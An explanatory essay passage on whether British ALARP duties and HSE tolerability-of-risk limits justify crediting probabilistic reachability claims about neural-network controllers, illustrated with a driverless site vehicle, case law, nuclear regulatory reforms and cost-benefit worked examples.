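# ALARP and tolerability of risk as grounds for accepting probabilistic safety claims about learned controllers

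## Learned controllers, reachability and the question of residual risk

ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable", is the common name for a duty in British safety law: whoever creates a risk (the "dutyholder") must reduce it so far as is reasonably practicable. The duty does not require proof that a hazard has gone. Some risk, which engineers call residual risk, usually remains once every chosen safety measure is in place. The tolerability framework of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, sorts such risks into three bands: unacceptable, tolerable if ALARP, and broadly acceptable.

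Engineers now use neural networks to control machines that can injure or kill people. They can seldom prove that such a network is safe in every circumstance, but they can often put a statistical bound on how frequently the machine reaches an unsafe state. Whether ALARP, the tolerability framework and similar regimes elsewhere give a principled reason to accept such a bound depends partly on the law and partly on what the bound means.

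### The vehicle and its control loop

Suppose a neural network steers a driverless vehicle that carries loads around an industrial site. The vehicle must stay out of the zones where people work. An emergency stop, built separately from the network, can cut the drive and apply the brakes.

The vehicle runs in a closed loop. Its sensors estimate where it is and which way it points, the controller turns that estimate into a steering command, the vehicle moves, and the sensors then measure a new position, which becomes the next input. In symbols, if *x*ₜ is the state of the vehicle at step *t* (its position, heading and speed), π is the controller and *f* is the physics of the vehicle, then

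*x*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₜ, π(*x*ₜ)).

A household thermostat works the same way, with a heater instead of steering and room temperature instead of position.

In a conventional controller, an engineer writes π by hand. For a learned controller, the engineer picks a neural network, a function with very many adjustable numbers, and an algorithm tunes those numbers until the network does well on simulated or recorded runs. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) lists autonomous vehicles, robotic manipulation and power systems among the uses, and argues that good test results are not enough where safety is at stake. Part of the problem is that nobody can read the tuned numbers as they would read a rule. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adds that learned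 robot controllers generalise poorly to situations unlike those in their training.

Checking the network by itself does not show that the vehicle is safe either. Software can prove, for instance, that the steering command never exceeds a certain angle, but a command that is harmless once may carry the vehicle into a work zone if the network repeats it for ten seconds. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-dosing system, makes the general point that tools verifying a network in isolation cannot establish that the closed loop stays safe over time.

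### Reachable sets and sound bounds

Reachability analysis covers the control loop as a whole. It starts with a set of states, such as every position and heading the vehicle might have as it leaves its loading bay, and determines which states the vehicle can enter from there within a given time. These states form the reachable set. If none of them lies in a work zone, the vehicle is safe for that period.

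Li and colleagues explain that computing the reachable set exactly is generally intractable when a neural network controls a nonlinear machine. Engineers instead compute a larger set that is certain to contain it. They start with the initial set, enclose everything the vehicle could do in one step in a simple shape, often a box, and use that shape as the starting point for the next step. The resulting bound is sound, which *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) defines as omitting no trajectory that the system could take, so even rare trajectories are included. The proof applies only to the modelled system, and it may not hold for a real vehicle whose tyres grip less well than the model assumes.

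If the computed set stays clear of the work zones, the engineer has a proof that the vehicle will not enter them. The engineer learns very little from an overlap, because it may consist entirely of states that the vehicle never enters. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) call such a result "inconclusive" in *Closing the Loop* and warn that it does not imply an unsafe system.

### Why sound bounds loosen

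Inconclusive results become common as the time horizon grows because the overestimate at each step carries into the next, which is called the wrapping effect. Suppose the true reachable set is a square of area 1, the software can store only upright boxes, and each step of the motion turns the set by 45 degrees. The smallest upright box around the turned square has area 2. The next step starts from that box, including its empty corners, and needs a box of area 4. After ten steps the true set still has area 1, but the computed set has area 1,024. Boxes also lose correlations. If the only vehicles far to the left are already steering right, the box will still include a vehicle that is far to the left and steering left.

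Real tools use better-fitting shapes and lose less precision at each step, but they still lose some. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, measured this loss on a simulated rover that resembles the site vehicle. A small neural network steered the rover past a round obstacle while its position estimate could be wrong by up to half a metre in each direction. They computed the set of states from which a collision was possible, once with a widely used box-based tool and once with a finer method that divides the space of states into a grid. The box-based set was 1.86 times as large as the grid-based set for a horizon of half a second, and 3.17 times as large for two and a half seconds. The grid-based set was itself somewhat too large, so these ratios probably understate how much the box-based set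 exceeds the true one.

The grid method doesn't work for every system, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With a hundred divisions per axis, the rover's three state variables (two for position, one for heading) give a million cells, while a drone with twelve would give 10²⁴. Larger networks also loosen the bounds, because the software has to enclose each layer's output before passing it to the next. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) described the build-up of approximation error over many steps as an existing challenge, and four years later Geng, Waite and colleagues were still working to contain it in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025). The tools have improved in the meantime. Akinwande and colleagues ran six of them on a standard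 set of twelve problems, eight of which have a true safety property to prove. Their own tool did best, proving six of the eight. None of the tools could prove the other two, which involve a quadrotor with twelve state variables and a spacecraft-docking task with only four.

Those problems are small by the standards of working robots. According to Manganaris and colleagues, many verification tools still handle only shallow or moderately deep networks of a simple kind, whereas leading robot controllers increasingly use transformers and diffusion models, which are far larger and more intricate. They expect the field to progress by accepting weaker guarantees in exchange for scale. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) go further in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*. They do not assume that the machine's dynamics are known, and they call a guarantee of perfect safety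 impractical and aim for safety with high probability. Even for a simple model of a car, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, used provably safe sets to guide the training of a steering network but checked the finished network statistically.

### What a probabilistic claim offers instead

The statistical check treats the controller as a black box. An engineer draws starting conditions and disturbances at random, runs the loop, and records what happens. Enough runs support a probabilistic reachability claim such as "with 99 per cent confidence, a random run enters the unsafe set with probability at most one in a thousand." The one in a thousand is the violation probability, ε, and the 99 per cent is the confidence, 1−β, where β is the chance that an unlucky draw of runs produces a false bound.

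Data-driven reachability analysis is attractive because it limits the computation needed. In the method of *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the number of runs needed does not grow with the time horizon, and at least 59 runs are needed to bound the violation probability at 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The method does not require computing bounds through the network's layers, so a larger network adds computation only by making each run take longer.

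The drawback is that the claim permits exceptions without locating them. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, point out that an estimate of the reachable set can miss a thin region far from the rest and still meet its probability guarantee. For the site vehicle, that region might be a work zone at the end of an unusual swerve. Something similar happened in the rover experiments of Lin and colleagues. For a conventional controller on the same kind of rover, they simulated 10,000 runs from each starting state, with random errors in the position estimate, and the sampling missed many states from which a collision was possible. A collision from those states required a particular sequence of errors, which random draws seldom produce.

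The missed states would be a serious defect if an adversary could choose the errors. But if the errors arise at random, in the proportions that the engineer sampled, a collision that almost never occurs in sampling will almost never occur on the site. Unlike a sound bound, a probabilistic claim depends on those proportions, so any mistake in them carries over to the claim.

### The argument for crediting the claim

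Suppose the company running the site has such a claim for its vehicle but no sound bound. The case for relying on the claim is as follows.

1. The law requires risk reduction and not proof of absence.
2. The law's limits are yearly risks, to which a controller's contribution can be computed.
3. A learned controller's failures can be given a probability.
4. A probabilistic reachability claim bounds that probability for the real system, and not only for the model.
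5. No further measure, stronger verification included, is reasonably practicable.

Therefore a certifier may credit the claim.

*Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (2023) treats ALARP as a fundamental requirement for any work covered by the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, including work with robots on nuclear sites. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which is about safety cases for advanced AI, presents ALARP as a way to avoid an awkward result in risk assessment, where even a negligible chance of sufficiently extreme harm would seem to rule an activity out. But requiring only what is practicable can also be too lenient. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) observes that for a new technology there may be no practicable way to reduce the risk to a level that the people affected would accept.

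That gap is why the argument needs limits as well as a duty. The limits apply to the yearly probability that a given exposed person dies (individual risk) and the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least a stated number of people (societal risk). A reachability claim is instead about the states a system can reach during a run. A vehicle can enter a work zone when nobody is there, and the emergency stop may halt it before it touches anyone, so someone has to convert the reachability figure into a yearly risk of death before comparing it with the limits.

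Premise 3 is more questionable than it looks. Most controllers of this kind always give the same output for the same input, and they do not wear out like a brake pad. A flaw in one is a systematic fault, which causes failure every time its triggering condition occurs. If "the probability of failure" means anything here, the chance must come from how often the triggering condition occurs at the site. Engineers call the distribution of situations that a system meets in use its operational profile.

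The fourth premise applies the statistics outside the laboratory, and specialists in the method are careful about it. Huang and colleagues note that guarantees of this type refer to the distribution that produced the data. An engineer who records runs with one controller and then installs another has changed that distribution. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) says that the conclusions of simulation-based checks depend strongly on how representative the sampled conditions are. One can also try to bound the gap between simulator and machine, as *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) does, but that bound too holds only with a stated confidence, so its chance of error must be added to the total.

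Even a correct and very small probability of failure would not satisfy the law on its own. A dutyholder who has shown that the vehicle rarely strays must still fit a cheap barrier if it would help, which is why premise 5 is needed. Stronger verification could be one such measure, and it is getting faster. On one benchmark, a unicycle with four state variables, Akinwande and colleagues completed in 79 seconds a proof that took an older tool about four and a half hours. A company that could honestly call a proof impracticable one year may therefore have to reconsider the next year.

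To credit a claim is to count it as support in a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The certifier is the regulator, independent assessor or internal safety authority who has to accept the case. In *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), the top-level claim is that the system is "acceptably safe", which typically includes showing that the risk is tolerable and ALARP.

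A certifier could give the reachability claim full credit, so that the safety of people on the site depends on the sampled behaviour of the steering network. Or the certifier could give it partial credit and rely on the emergency stop, fences and speed limits for the rest of the safety case. The second arrangement is closer to existing practice on nuclear sites, where protective barriers are usually external to the robot. If the emergency stop works independently of the network, the site can withstand a steering failure that would otherwise injure someone, so the certifier can accept a looser bound on how often such failures happen.

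## Tolerable, unacceptable and broadly acceptable risk

The limits in the argument's second premise began in the nuclear industry. Sir Frank Layfield chaired the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station planned for the Suffolk coast. In his 1986 report, he recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power stations was tolerable, so that Parliament and the public could debate them. Until then, most people had treated industrial risk as a matter for experts, many of whom thought the numbers too uncertain or too difficult for anyone else.

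The result was HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), written for the general public. HSE invited comments and published them all. A second public inquiry, into a station at Hinkley Point, examined the document closely and broadly accepted it. HSE issued a revised edition in 1992. By then regulators were applying the same approach to other major hazards. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), usually called R2P2, extended it to every risk covered by the Health and Safety at Work Act.

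R2P2 is now in the National Archives, but its framework is still current policy. In June 2025 HSE announced that it was moving the framework onto web pages and did not intend to change the principles. Its page on how it regulates confirms that the principles are unchanged and that HSE still relies on them. The framework explains how HSE reaches its own decisions, and HSE says it is not guidance for dutyholders. Companies that use it have to allow for that difference in purpose.

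The yearly limits are HSE policy, not law, so Premise 2 needs a correction. HSE describes them as guidelines for people to interpret with common sense, and applies them only to risks of death.

### The three regions

A regulator who follows the framework first asks whether a risk is unacceptable, meaning so great, or with an outcome so bad, that nobody should run it at all. If not, the regulator asks whether it is broadly acceptable, meaning already so small that no further precaution is necessary. A risk between these two regions is "tolerable if ALARP", meaning a dutyholder may run it only after reducing it as far as is reasonably practicable.

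HSE has distinguished "tolerable" from "acceptable" risk since 1988. People who accept a risk are prepared to take it more or less as it is, while people who tolerate one live with it for some benefit, on the understanding that someone is controlling it properly and will reduce it further when they can. If the site vehicle's risk falls in the middle, tolerable region, the company has to review it from time to time to see whether new knowledge or techniques would lower it.

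The regions also rest on different moral ideas. In the upper region, HSE applies a criterion of equity, under which nobody should have to bear more than a certain risk, however much other people gain. In the lower regions, utility predominates, so HSE weighs the cost of a precaution against its benefit. In every region, HSE expects the dutyholder's controls to match relevant good practice, whatever the risk estimate.

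### Limits on individual risk

HSE marks the two boundaries with three figures for individual risk.

| Boundary | Yearly risk of death | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above this, for workers | 1 in 1,000 | Activities that are hardest to control |
| Unacceptable above this, for the public | 1 in 10,000 | A tenth of the workers' limit |
| Broadly acceptable below this, for both | 1 in 1,000,000 | Comparison with everyday risks |

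The workers' limit reflects international agreements and the record of dangerous jobs. In the tolerability document, HSE put the risk of death for high-risk groups in relatively risky industries, such as mining, at about 1 in 1,000 a year. It proposed the same figure as the maximum that any substantial category of workers should bear for a large part of a working life. Over forty years, a worker at this limit would have a nearly 4 per cent chance of dying at work. When HSE wrote, a British man of 20 had about a 1 in 1,100 chance of dying within a year from any cause, so a job at the limit would have roughly doubled that chance.

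The public limit is ten times lower and applies to people who have a risk imposed on them in the wider interest of society. The factor of ten is a judgement rather than a calculated result. It fits HSE's observation that people demand much lower levels for risks others impose on them than for risks they choose.

For the lower boundary, HSE started from the background risk of death, which it put at about 1 in 100 a year averaged over a lifetime. An extra risk of one in a million a year raises that by one part in ten thousand. People already accept risks of about this size, or larger, for the benefits of gas, electricity and air travel. HSE also noted that electricity saves many more lives than it takes, for example by powering lifts and life-support machines.

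An assessor also has to state whose risk a figure describes. HSE generally assesses individual risk for a "hypothetical person", whom it assumes to have a fixed relation to the hazard. On the industrial site, this could be a loader who spends every shift beside the vehicle's route. Suppose the loader's risk is 1 in 2,000 a year and the other 199 employees never go near the vehicle. The average across the workforce is then 1 in 400,000, which looks reassuring, but an assessment for the hypothetical loader would still show the risk of 1 in 2,000.

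HSE uses stricter figures when it advises planning authorities on new housing near chemical plants. It advises against most significant housing developments where the hypothetical resident's risk of death would exceed 10 in a million a year, raises no safety objection below 1 in a million, and looks more closely at cases in between. The figures are stricter because refusing permission for unbuilt houses is cheap compared with making an existing development safer. The same reasoning could apply to a learned controller that a company has not yet installed, since keeping the old controller may cost little.

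### Societal risk and large accidents

An accident can be rare enough to keep individual risk very low and still kill many people at once. Regulators describe such hazards with an FN curve, which plots the yearly frequency of accidents that kill *N* or more people against *N*. Suppose a plant has three possible accidents: one that kills one person once in 100 years, one that kills 10 people once in 1,000 years, and one that kills 60 people once in 10,000 years. All three count towards the frequency at *N* = 1, which is 0.0111 a year. Only the worst accident counts at *N* = 50, so the frequency there is 0.0001 a year.

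HSE fixed one point on this graph. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial activity, such as a chemical complex or a pipeline, as intolerable if the estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The plant in the example is below this limit, at 1 in 10,000 a year.

The figure goes back to Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where people lived close to a group of hazardous installations. Parliament discussed reports on the risk there, and ministers judged it just tolerable once the operators had made improvements. HSE based its criterion on this single political judgement, and an official advisory committee later endorsed it for the transport of dangerous substances. HSE restricts the criterion to major industrial installations and warns that it may not suit risks such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

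Expected deaths alone would not justify a separate limit. If a plant is exactly at the limit and each such accident kills 50 people, the expected toll is 0.01 deaths a year. The expected toll is five times as high at a firm with 1,000 employees who each face a yearly risk of death of 1 in 20,000, yet that risk is well inside the tolerable region. Individual risk would not justify a separate limit either. If 100,000 people live around the plant and are equally likely to be among the 50, each faces a yearly risk of 1 in 10 million, about the same as the risk from lightning.

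HSE argues for going beyond these averages because society reacts to a disaster as a single event. After a railway disaster, the political response may show that the public finds the total risk unacceptable, however low the risk to each passenger. People also judge a hazard more harshly if they dread it, do not understand it or could not escape from it. Its burden may also fall unfairly on one neighbourhood, or on the young or old. HSE admits that there are no agreed weights for these factors, such as how to weigh the death of a child against that of an elderly person.

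These concerns can outweigh a low risk figure even when accidents are small. In the late 1990s, the average yearly risk of death from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million, below the broadly acceptable line. HSE still took firm enforcement action because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and endangering their tenants.

For the site vehicle, the 50-death criterion matters only if a collision could start something larger, such as a fire at a fuel store. The criterion also counts only deaths in a single event, so it can miss the total harm from a software flaw. If a manufacturer copies the same flawed network into vehicles at many sites, the flaw could kill 50 people in separate accidents and the criterion would not apply to any of them.

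### From regions to radiation doses

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over nuclear safety from HSE, expresses the regions as numerical targets. Its inspectors judge operators' safety cases against its Safety Assessment Principles, and the targets in the 2014 edition generally have two values. The Basic Safety Level corresponds to the top of the tolerable region, and a new plant should at least meet it. The Basic Safety Objective corresponds to the top of the broadly acceptable region. For a person off the site, the Level for the yearly risk of death from accidents is 1 in 10,000 and the Objective is 1 in a million, the same figures HSE uses for the public.

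Operators measure routine radiation as a dose, in millisieverts (mSv). ONR converts dose to a risk of death using the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the risk of fatal cancer is proportional to dose down to zero. Radiation-protection bodies commonly put that risk at around 5 per cent per sievert. At that rate, the 2014 Objective for a member of the public near a nuclear site, 0.02 mSv a year, corresponds to a risk of one in a million from each year's dose.

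The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) looked for ways to build nuclear projects faster and more cheaply, and it recommended that the government define the tolerability of risk for the nuclear sector (Recommendation 6). In its March 2026 reply, the UK government praised HSE's framework but argued that the nuclear sector had come to interpret it too cautiously. It called the 0.02 mSv target overly conservative because the average person in Britain receives 2.6 mSv a year from all sources.

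The target is less than 1 per cent of the average dose, but this comparison doesn't determine how much an operator may add. Much of the average dose comes from nature or medical treatment, and people may reasonably want a tighter limit on a dose that a neighbouring business imposes on them.

The government promised an expert panel that would report by June 2026. It asked the panel to compare the nuclear regulators' approach with those of foreign and other British regulators. The panel was also to consider whether R2P2's concepts can properly balance nuclear risks against nuclear benefits, and whether it is appropriate to derive numerical targets from R2P2. Finally, it was to consider whether the government should direct ONR to treat risks at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP unless there are compelling reasons not to. The government ruled out changes to the linear no-threshold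 model, the legal dose limits, and HSE's general framework, including its numerical boundaries.

The direction to ONR would matter most for probabilistic claims. At present, an operator who shows that a risk is below one in a million must still take any further reasonably practicable precaution. Under the direction, a credible figure below that level would usually be enough, so the safety case would rely more on a sound statistical bound. The change would apply only to the nuclear sector, so the company with the driverless vehicle would benefit only if its site were a nuclear one.

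In July 2026, without waiting for the panel, ONR (2026) consulted on new principles that would replace Basic Safety Objectives with "Regulatory Focus Levels" and raise several of the values.

| Yearly dose | 2014 Objective (mSv) | Proposed Focus Level (mSv) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation, employee who does not work with radiation | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Normal operation, person off site | 0.02 | 0.1 |

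| Dose under fault conditions | 2014 Objective (mSv) | Proposed Focus Level (mSv) |
|---|---|---|
| Person on site | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Person off site | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The new name reflects a narrower purpose. Inspectors use a Focus Level to decide where to spend their time, and they should not seek further improvements once a plant meets it. ONR stresses that the Focus Levels are not targets for dutyholders, who may choose their own measures. It set the on-site value for normal operation at half of 1 mSv because an official code of practice already calls for employers to make doses above 1 mSv unlikely. For the off-site value, it considered the doses around existing sites, the designs of modern plants, and how accurately anyone can measure such small doses.

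The off-site value also departs from HSE's framework. With the same 5 per cent coefficient, 0.1 mSv carries a risk of about five in a million, which is above HSE's broadly acceptable line. ONR judges this risk low enough that it would not normally give it attention. That may be a sensible use of inspectors, but it means they would not normally examine some risks that HSE considers too high to be broadly acceptable.

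The panel is late. Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported on 30 September that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found that only 10 of the review's 47 recommendations had seen significant progress and that the clarification of risk definitions was more than 90 days overdue. ONR plans to publish the final principles by the end of 2026 but intends to update its risk framework only after it receives the panel's findings, so the proposed values may change again. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) gives the end of 2027 as the target for the whole programme, depending on how long legislation takes. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex criticise the direction of the reforms in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), arguing that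 the government is relying on assumption instead of evidence and playing down the safety risks.

### Objections to setting limits

One fair criticism of the limits is that they are based on old accident statistics. The workers' limit reflects the most dangerous jobs of a generation ago, and death rates across industry were already well below it when R2P2 appeared. According to HSE, the yearly death rate in 1999/2000 was about 1 in 13,000 in agriculture, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 390,000 in services. A vehicle that exposed the loader to a yearly risk of 1 in 2,000 would meet the upper limit but be more than six times as dangerous as the average job in agriculture.

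HSE replies that "these limits rarely bite". They only rule out the worst cases, and the duty to do what is reasonably practicable pushes most risks far below them. The gap between the upper limit and actual death rates is also somewhat smaller than it looks, because the rates are averages over whole industries, while the limit applies to the most exposed groups within them. The reply works as a defence of the framework, but it makes the upper limit much less useful to someone arguing for a learned controller, because passing a test that nearly every employer passes is weak evidence that the controller is safe enough. The complaint applies less to the lower boundary, which depends on the general background of risk, and that changes more slowly than workplace accident rates.

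Another objection is that calling a risk tolerable suggests somebody has agreed to it, but nobody asked the residents of Canvey Island individually, and the loader may have had no say in whether a neural network would steer the vehicle. HSE conceded much of this in 1988, writing that individuals do not bear such risks of their own free will and that the benefits often go to other people, as when a dam endangers the valley below it and supplies a distant town. Its answer was that society has to settle these questions as it settles other large transfers of benefits and burdens, through public discussion, elected institutions and the courts. The upper limit protects individuals from the outcome of that process, because it applies however much other people benefit.

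This is a reasonable account of why a majority may impose a risk, though it falls short of individual consent. It also depends on the discussion having taken place, as it did for nuclear power through two long public inquiries and a published consultation. Their outcome does not automatically apply to another technology. HSE observed that people tolerate a hazard less readily when they do not understand its cause, and few people understand why a neural network steers as it does. HSE allows for this by letting its figures be adjusted for societal concerns. A certifier who applies the nuclear figures to a learned controller is assuming that the public would tolerate the same level of risk from it.

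The remaining difficulty is how to treat harm with no obvious upper bound. One common way to extend the 50-death criterion is to lower the permitted frequency in proportion as the number of deaths rises. An accident that killed 5,000 people would then be intolerable above 1 in 500,000 a year, and one that killed all eight billion people alive would be intolerable above roughly 1 in 800 billion a year. Nobody could demonstrate a frequency that low by testing, so a strict limit would forbid any activity with even a remote possibility of killing everyone.

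ALARP, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* proposes as the solution, does not give the protection of an upper limit on risk. A duty to take practicable precautions would not stop a project even if the best of those precautions left a serious chance of catastrophe. Someone still has to decide how large a chance is too large, and an old judgement about Canvey Island is a poor guide to that decision.

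The site vehicle does not raise this problem because its weight and top speed are known, it works in a fenced area, and an engineer can count the people it might hit. The numerical limits suit a learned controller best when the damage its machine can do is bounded.

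## What "reasonably practicable" requires

The legal duty comes from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which sets no limits on the risk of death. Keeping risk under HSE's limits therefore does not satisfy the law, even where an engineer can count the people a vehicle might hit. Section 2 requires every employer to ensure the health and safety of its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 3 extends the duty to other people whom the business puts at risk, such as visiting drivers and neighbours. Section 6 covers whoever designs, makes or supplies equipment for use at work, and requires designers and manufacturers to do any research needed to discover its dangers. Both the company that runs the site vehicle and the manufacturer that built it therefore have duties.

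### The test and the burden of proof

The Act leaves "reasonably practicable" undefined. Regulators take its meaning from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a Court of Appeal case about a miner killed when an underground roadway collapsed. The Board argued that shoring up every roadway in every mine would cost too much, but only some roadways needed support, and the Board had not shown that securing those was unreasonable.

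Lord Justice Asquith explained that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The mine owner has to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may refuse a precaution only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The owner has to do this before any accident, using what is known at the time. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, an introduction for the regulator's staff, gives two deliberately easy examples. Spending £1 million to spare five people bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

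In a criminal case, once the prosecution has shown that an employer exposed somebody to a risk, section 40 of the Act requires the employer to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. In *R v Chargot* (2008), which followed the death of a worker driving a dumper truck, the House of Lords held that prosecutors need not identify the particular failing behind an accident. Prosecutors also need not prove that anyone was injured. In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), the museum's cooling system had contained the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease, and the Court of Appeal held that a possibility of danger to the public was enough. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the October 2025 edition of its guide for inspectors, also treats a reasonably foreseeable possibility of harm as a risk.

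A driverless vehicle that strays into an occupied work zone could therefore put its operator in breach even if the emergency stop works and nobody is hurt. Prosecutors would not have to find the flaw in the network. The Court of Appeal defended the reversed burden in *R v Davies* (2002), partly because the defendant should know the relevant facts. That reasoning applies only partly to a company running a neural network, which knows how it tested the network and which precautions it rejected but may not know why the network steers as it does.

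A 1989 European directive obliges employers to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work". The European Commission took Britain to court, arguing that it had weakened this duty by adding "so far as is reasonably practicable". In *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-127/05), the European Court of Justice dismissed the case in 2007. It held that the directive did not make employers liable regardless of fault, and that the Commission had not proved its complaint. The judgment left the qualified duty in place without endorsing it.

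The first premise of the argument for crediting a probabilistic claim is therefore correct but incomplete. The law does require risk reduction rather than proof that risk is absent, but the company must still prove that nothing more was reasonably practicable. A bound on the failure rate is not, by itself, evidence of that.

### The order of an ALARP case

Inspectors expect an ALARP case to start with relevant good practice, meaning the controls that regulators already accept as enough for that kind of hazard. In most workplaces, the case needs nothing more. For example, a warehouse that follows the accepted rules for forklift trucks doesn't need to calculate the risk of death.

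"Good practice" here means practice good enough to meet the law. ONR tells inspectors not to expect best practice, which goes further, and HSE warns its staff that a few employers adopting a stricter standard does not make it compulsory. If one manufacturer proves mathematically that its controller is safe, its competitors do not automatically have to do the same.

ONR ranks the sources of good practice by the weight they would probably carry in court. Approved codes of practice come first, because a court will presume that a defendant who ignored one broke the law, unless the defendant complied in some other way. Regulators' guidance comes next, followed by other documents, such as national and international standards, and finally unwritten industry practice. Legislation does not mention good practice, so a dutyholder may use a different method if it can show that the method controls the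 risk at least as well.

ISO 3691-4, the international standard for driverless industrial trucks, covers parts of the site vehicle well, such as how it detects people in its path. The steering network is harder to justify. If accepted practice is for one engineer to write the steering rules and another to check them, the company has to show that training a network and testing it statistically is no worse. The network's failure rate would help only if the company has a comparable rate for the conventional controller.

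For new technology, HSE advises following good practice as far as it applies and then asking what else would reduce the risk. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a circular on major chemical hazards that it has since withdrawn, expressed this second step as two questions for the operator: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?"

The company with the vehicle might list a lower speed, a different route, deliveries when nobody is working nearby, an extra sensor, or a return to the old controller. ONR expects such a list to start with the safest option and to include partial and combined measures. It also prefers removing a hazard to reducing it, and reducing it to controlling it, so a route that avoids people altogether ranks above better steering.

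Common sense can settle many of these options. A dutyholder can leave out a measure that is plainly expensive and would barely reduce the risk, but must adopt one that is cheap and would reduce the risk substantially. HSE reserves formal cost-benefit analysis for less obvious cases, often in high-hazard industries or with new technology that could do serious harm. ONR adds that such an analysis can never demonstrate ALARP on its own. A dutyholder also cannot use it to justify an intolerable risk, excuse poor engineering, or reject relevant good practice without an alternative that is at least as good.

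A dutyholder must follow this process whatever the size of the risk, and a low risk estimate is never an ALARP case on its own. ONR points out that a risk can be broadly acceptable before the dutyholder has done everything reasonably practicable, and can still be unacceptable afterwards.

### Pricing a precaution

Suppose that twenty people work along the vehicle's route, that each faces a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of being killed by it, and that the company already follows relevant good practice. The company is considering a second positioning system, independent of the network, which would stop the vehicle at the edge of a work zone. The system would cut each person's risk to 1 in 100,000 a year and last ten years. The expected number of deaths it would avert is

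20 × 10 × (1/10,000 − 1/100,000) = 0.018.

To compare this with a cost, the company needs a value of preventing a fatality. Economists derive one from what people would pay for a slightly lower risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay £16.50 to cut their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £1.65 million to prevent, on average, one death. That is about the figure HSE used in 2008. Inflation alone would have raised it to roughly £2.5 million by now. A real assessment would use the government's latest value, and the thresholds below would change in proportion.

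| Disproportion factor | Cost threshold at £1.65 million per fatality | Cost threshold at £2.5 million per fatality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (costs equal benefits) | £29,700 | £45,000 |
| 3 | £89,100 | £135,000 |
| 10 | £297,000 | £450,000 |

Under an ordinary cost-benefit test, with a factor of 1, the system would be worth buying if it cost less than £29,700 at the 2008 value. Gross disproportion raises that threshold, so the company has to buy the system unless it costs more than £89,100 with a factor of 3, or £297,000 with a factor of 10.

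No statute or court has settled what the factor should be. ONR cites John Locke, a former head of HSE, who suggested at the Sizewell B inquiry a factor of up to 3 for workers and, for the public, about 2 when the risk is low and around 10 when it is higher. If the twenty people were neighbours rather than employees, a risk of 1 in 10,000 would put them at HSE's upper limit for the public, and the factor would be about 10. A supplier's quotation of £150,000 would be too high under Locke's factor for workers but well within the limit under a factor of 10. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce describes a slightly different practice in the nuclear industry, with a factor of 10 at the Basic Safety Level and 1 at the Basic Safety Objective. In its circular, HSE also suggested 10 as a maximum but said it was unclear how the factor should rise with the risk.

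The company may count lost profit as a cost in the calculation, but if the vehicle would be out of service for maintenance anyway, it may count only the extra downtime. It may not argue that it cannot afford the system, because ONR holds every dutyholder to the same standard whatever its resources. The benefits in the table are somewhat too low because they leave out the injuries the system would prevent. A full analysis would also discount future costs and benefits.

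The example treats both risks as known. A company that has only upper bounds on them can't find the benefit by subtracting one from the other, because the true risk with the new system might be far below its bound. To justify refusing the system, it should assume that the system would remove the risk completely. The benefit is then at most 20 × 10 × 1/10,000 = 0.02 deaths averted, which gives a threshold of £99,000 at the 2008 value and a factor of 3. An upper bound on the present risk therefore limits the value of every further precaution against it. This is probably the most useful contribution a probabilistic reachability claim can make to an ALARP case, provided that the claim is true and someone has converted it into a yearly risk of death.

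The cap never reaches zero, though. If each worker's risk were at most one in a million a year, further precautions could avert no more than 0.0002 deaths over ten years, and the cap would be £990. The company could then refuse a £50,000 sensor, but it would still have to put up a £200 mirror at a blind corner if the mirror removed a quarter of the remaining risk. HSE's circular was more lenient at this level of risk. It assumed that an operator who followed good practice need do no more, except at least consider obvious and cheap measures.

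### Good practice applied rigidly

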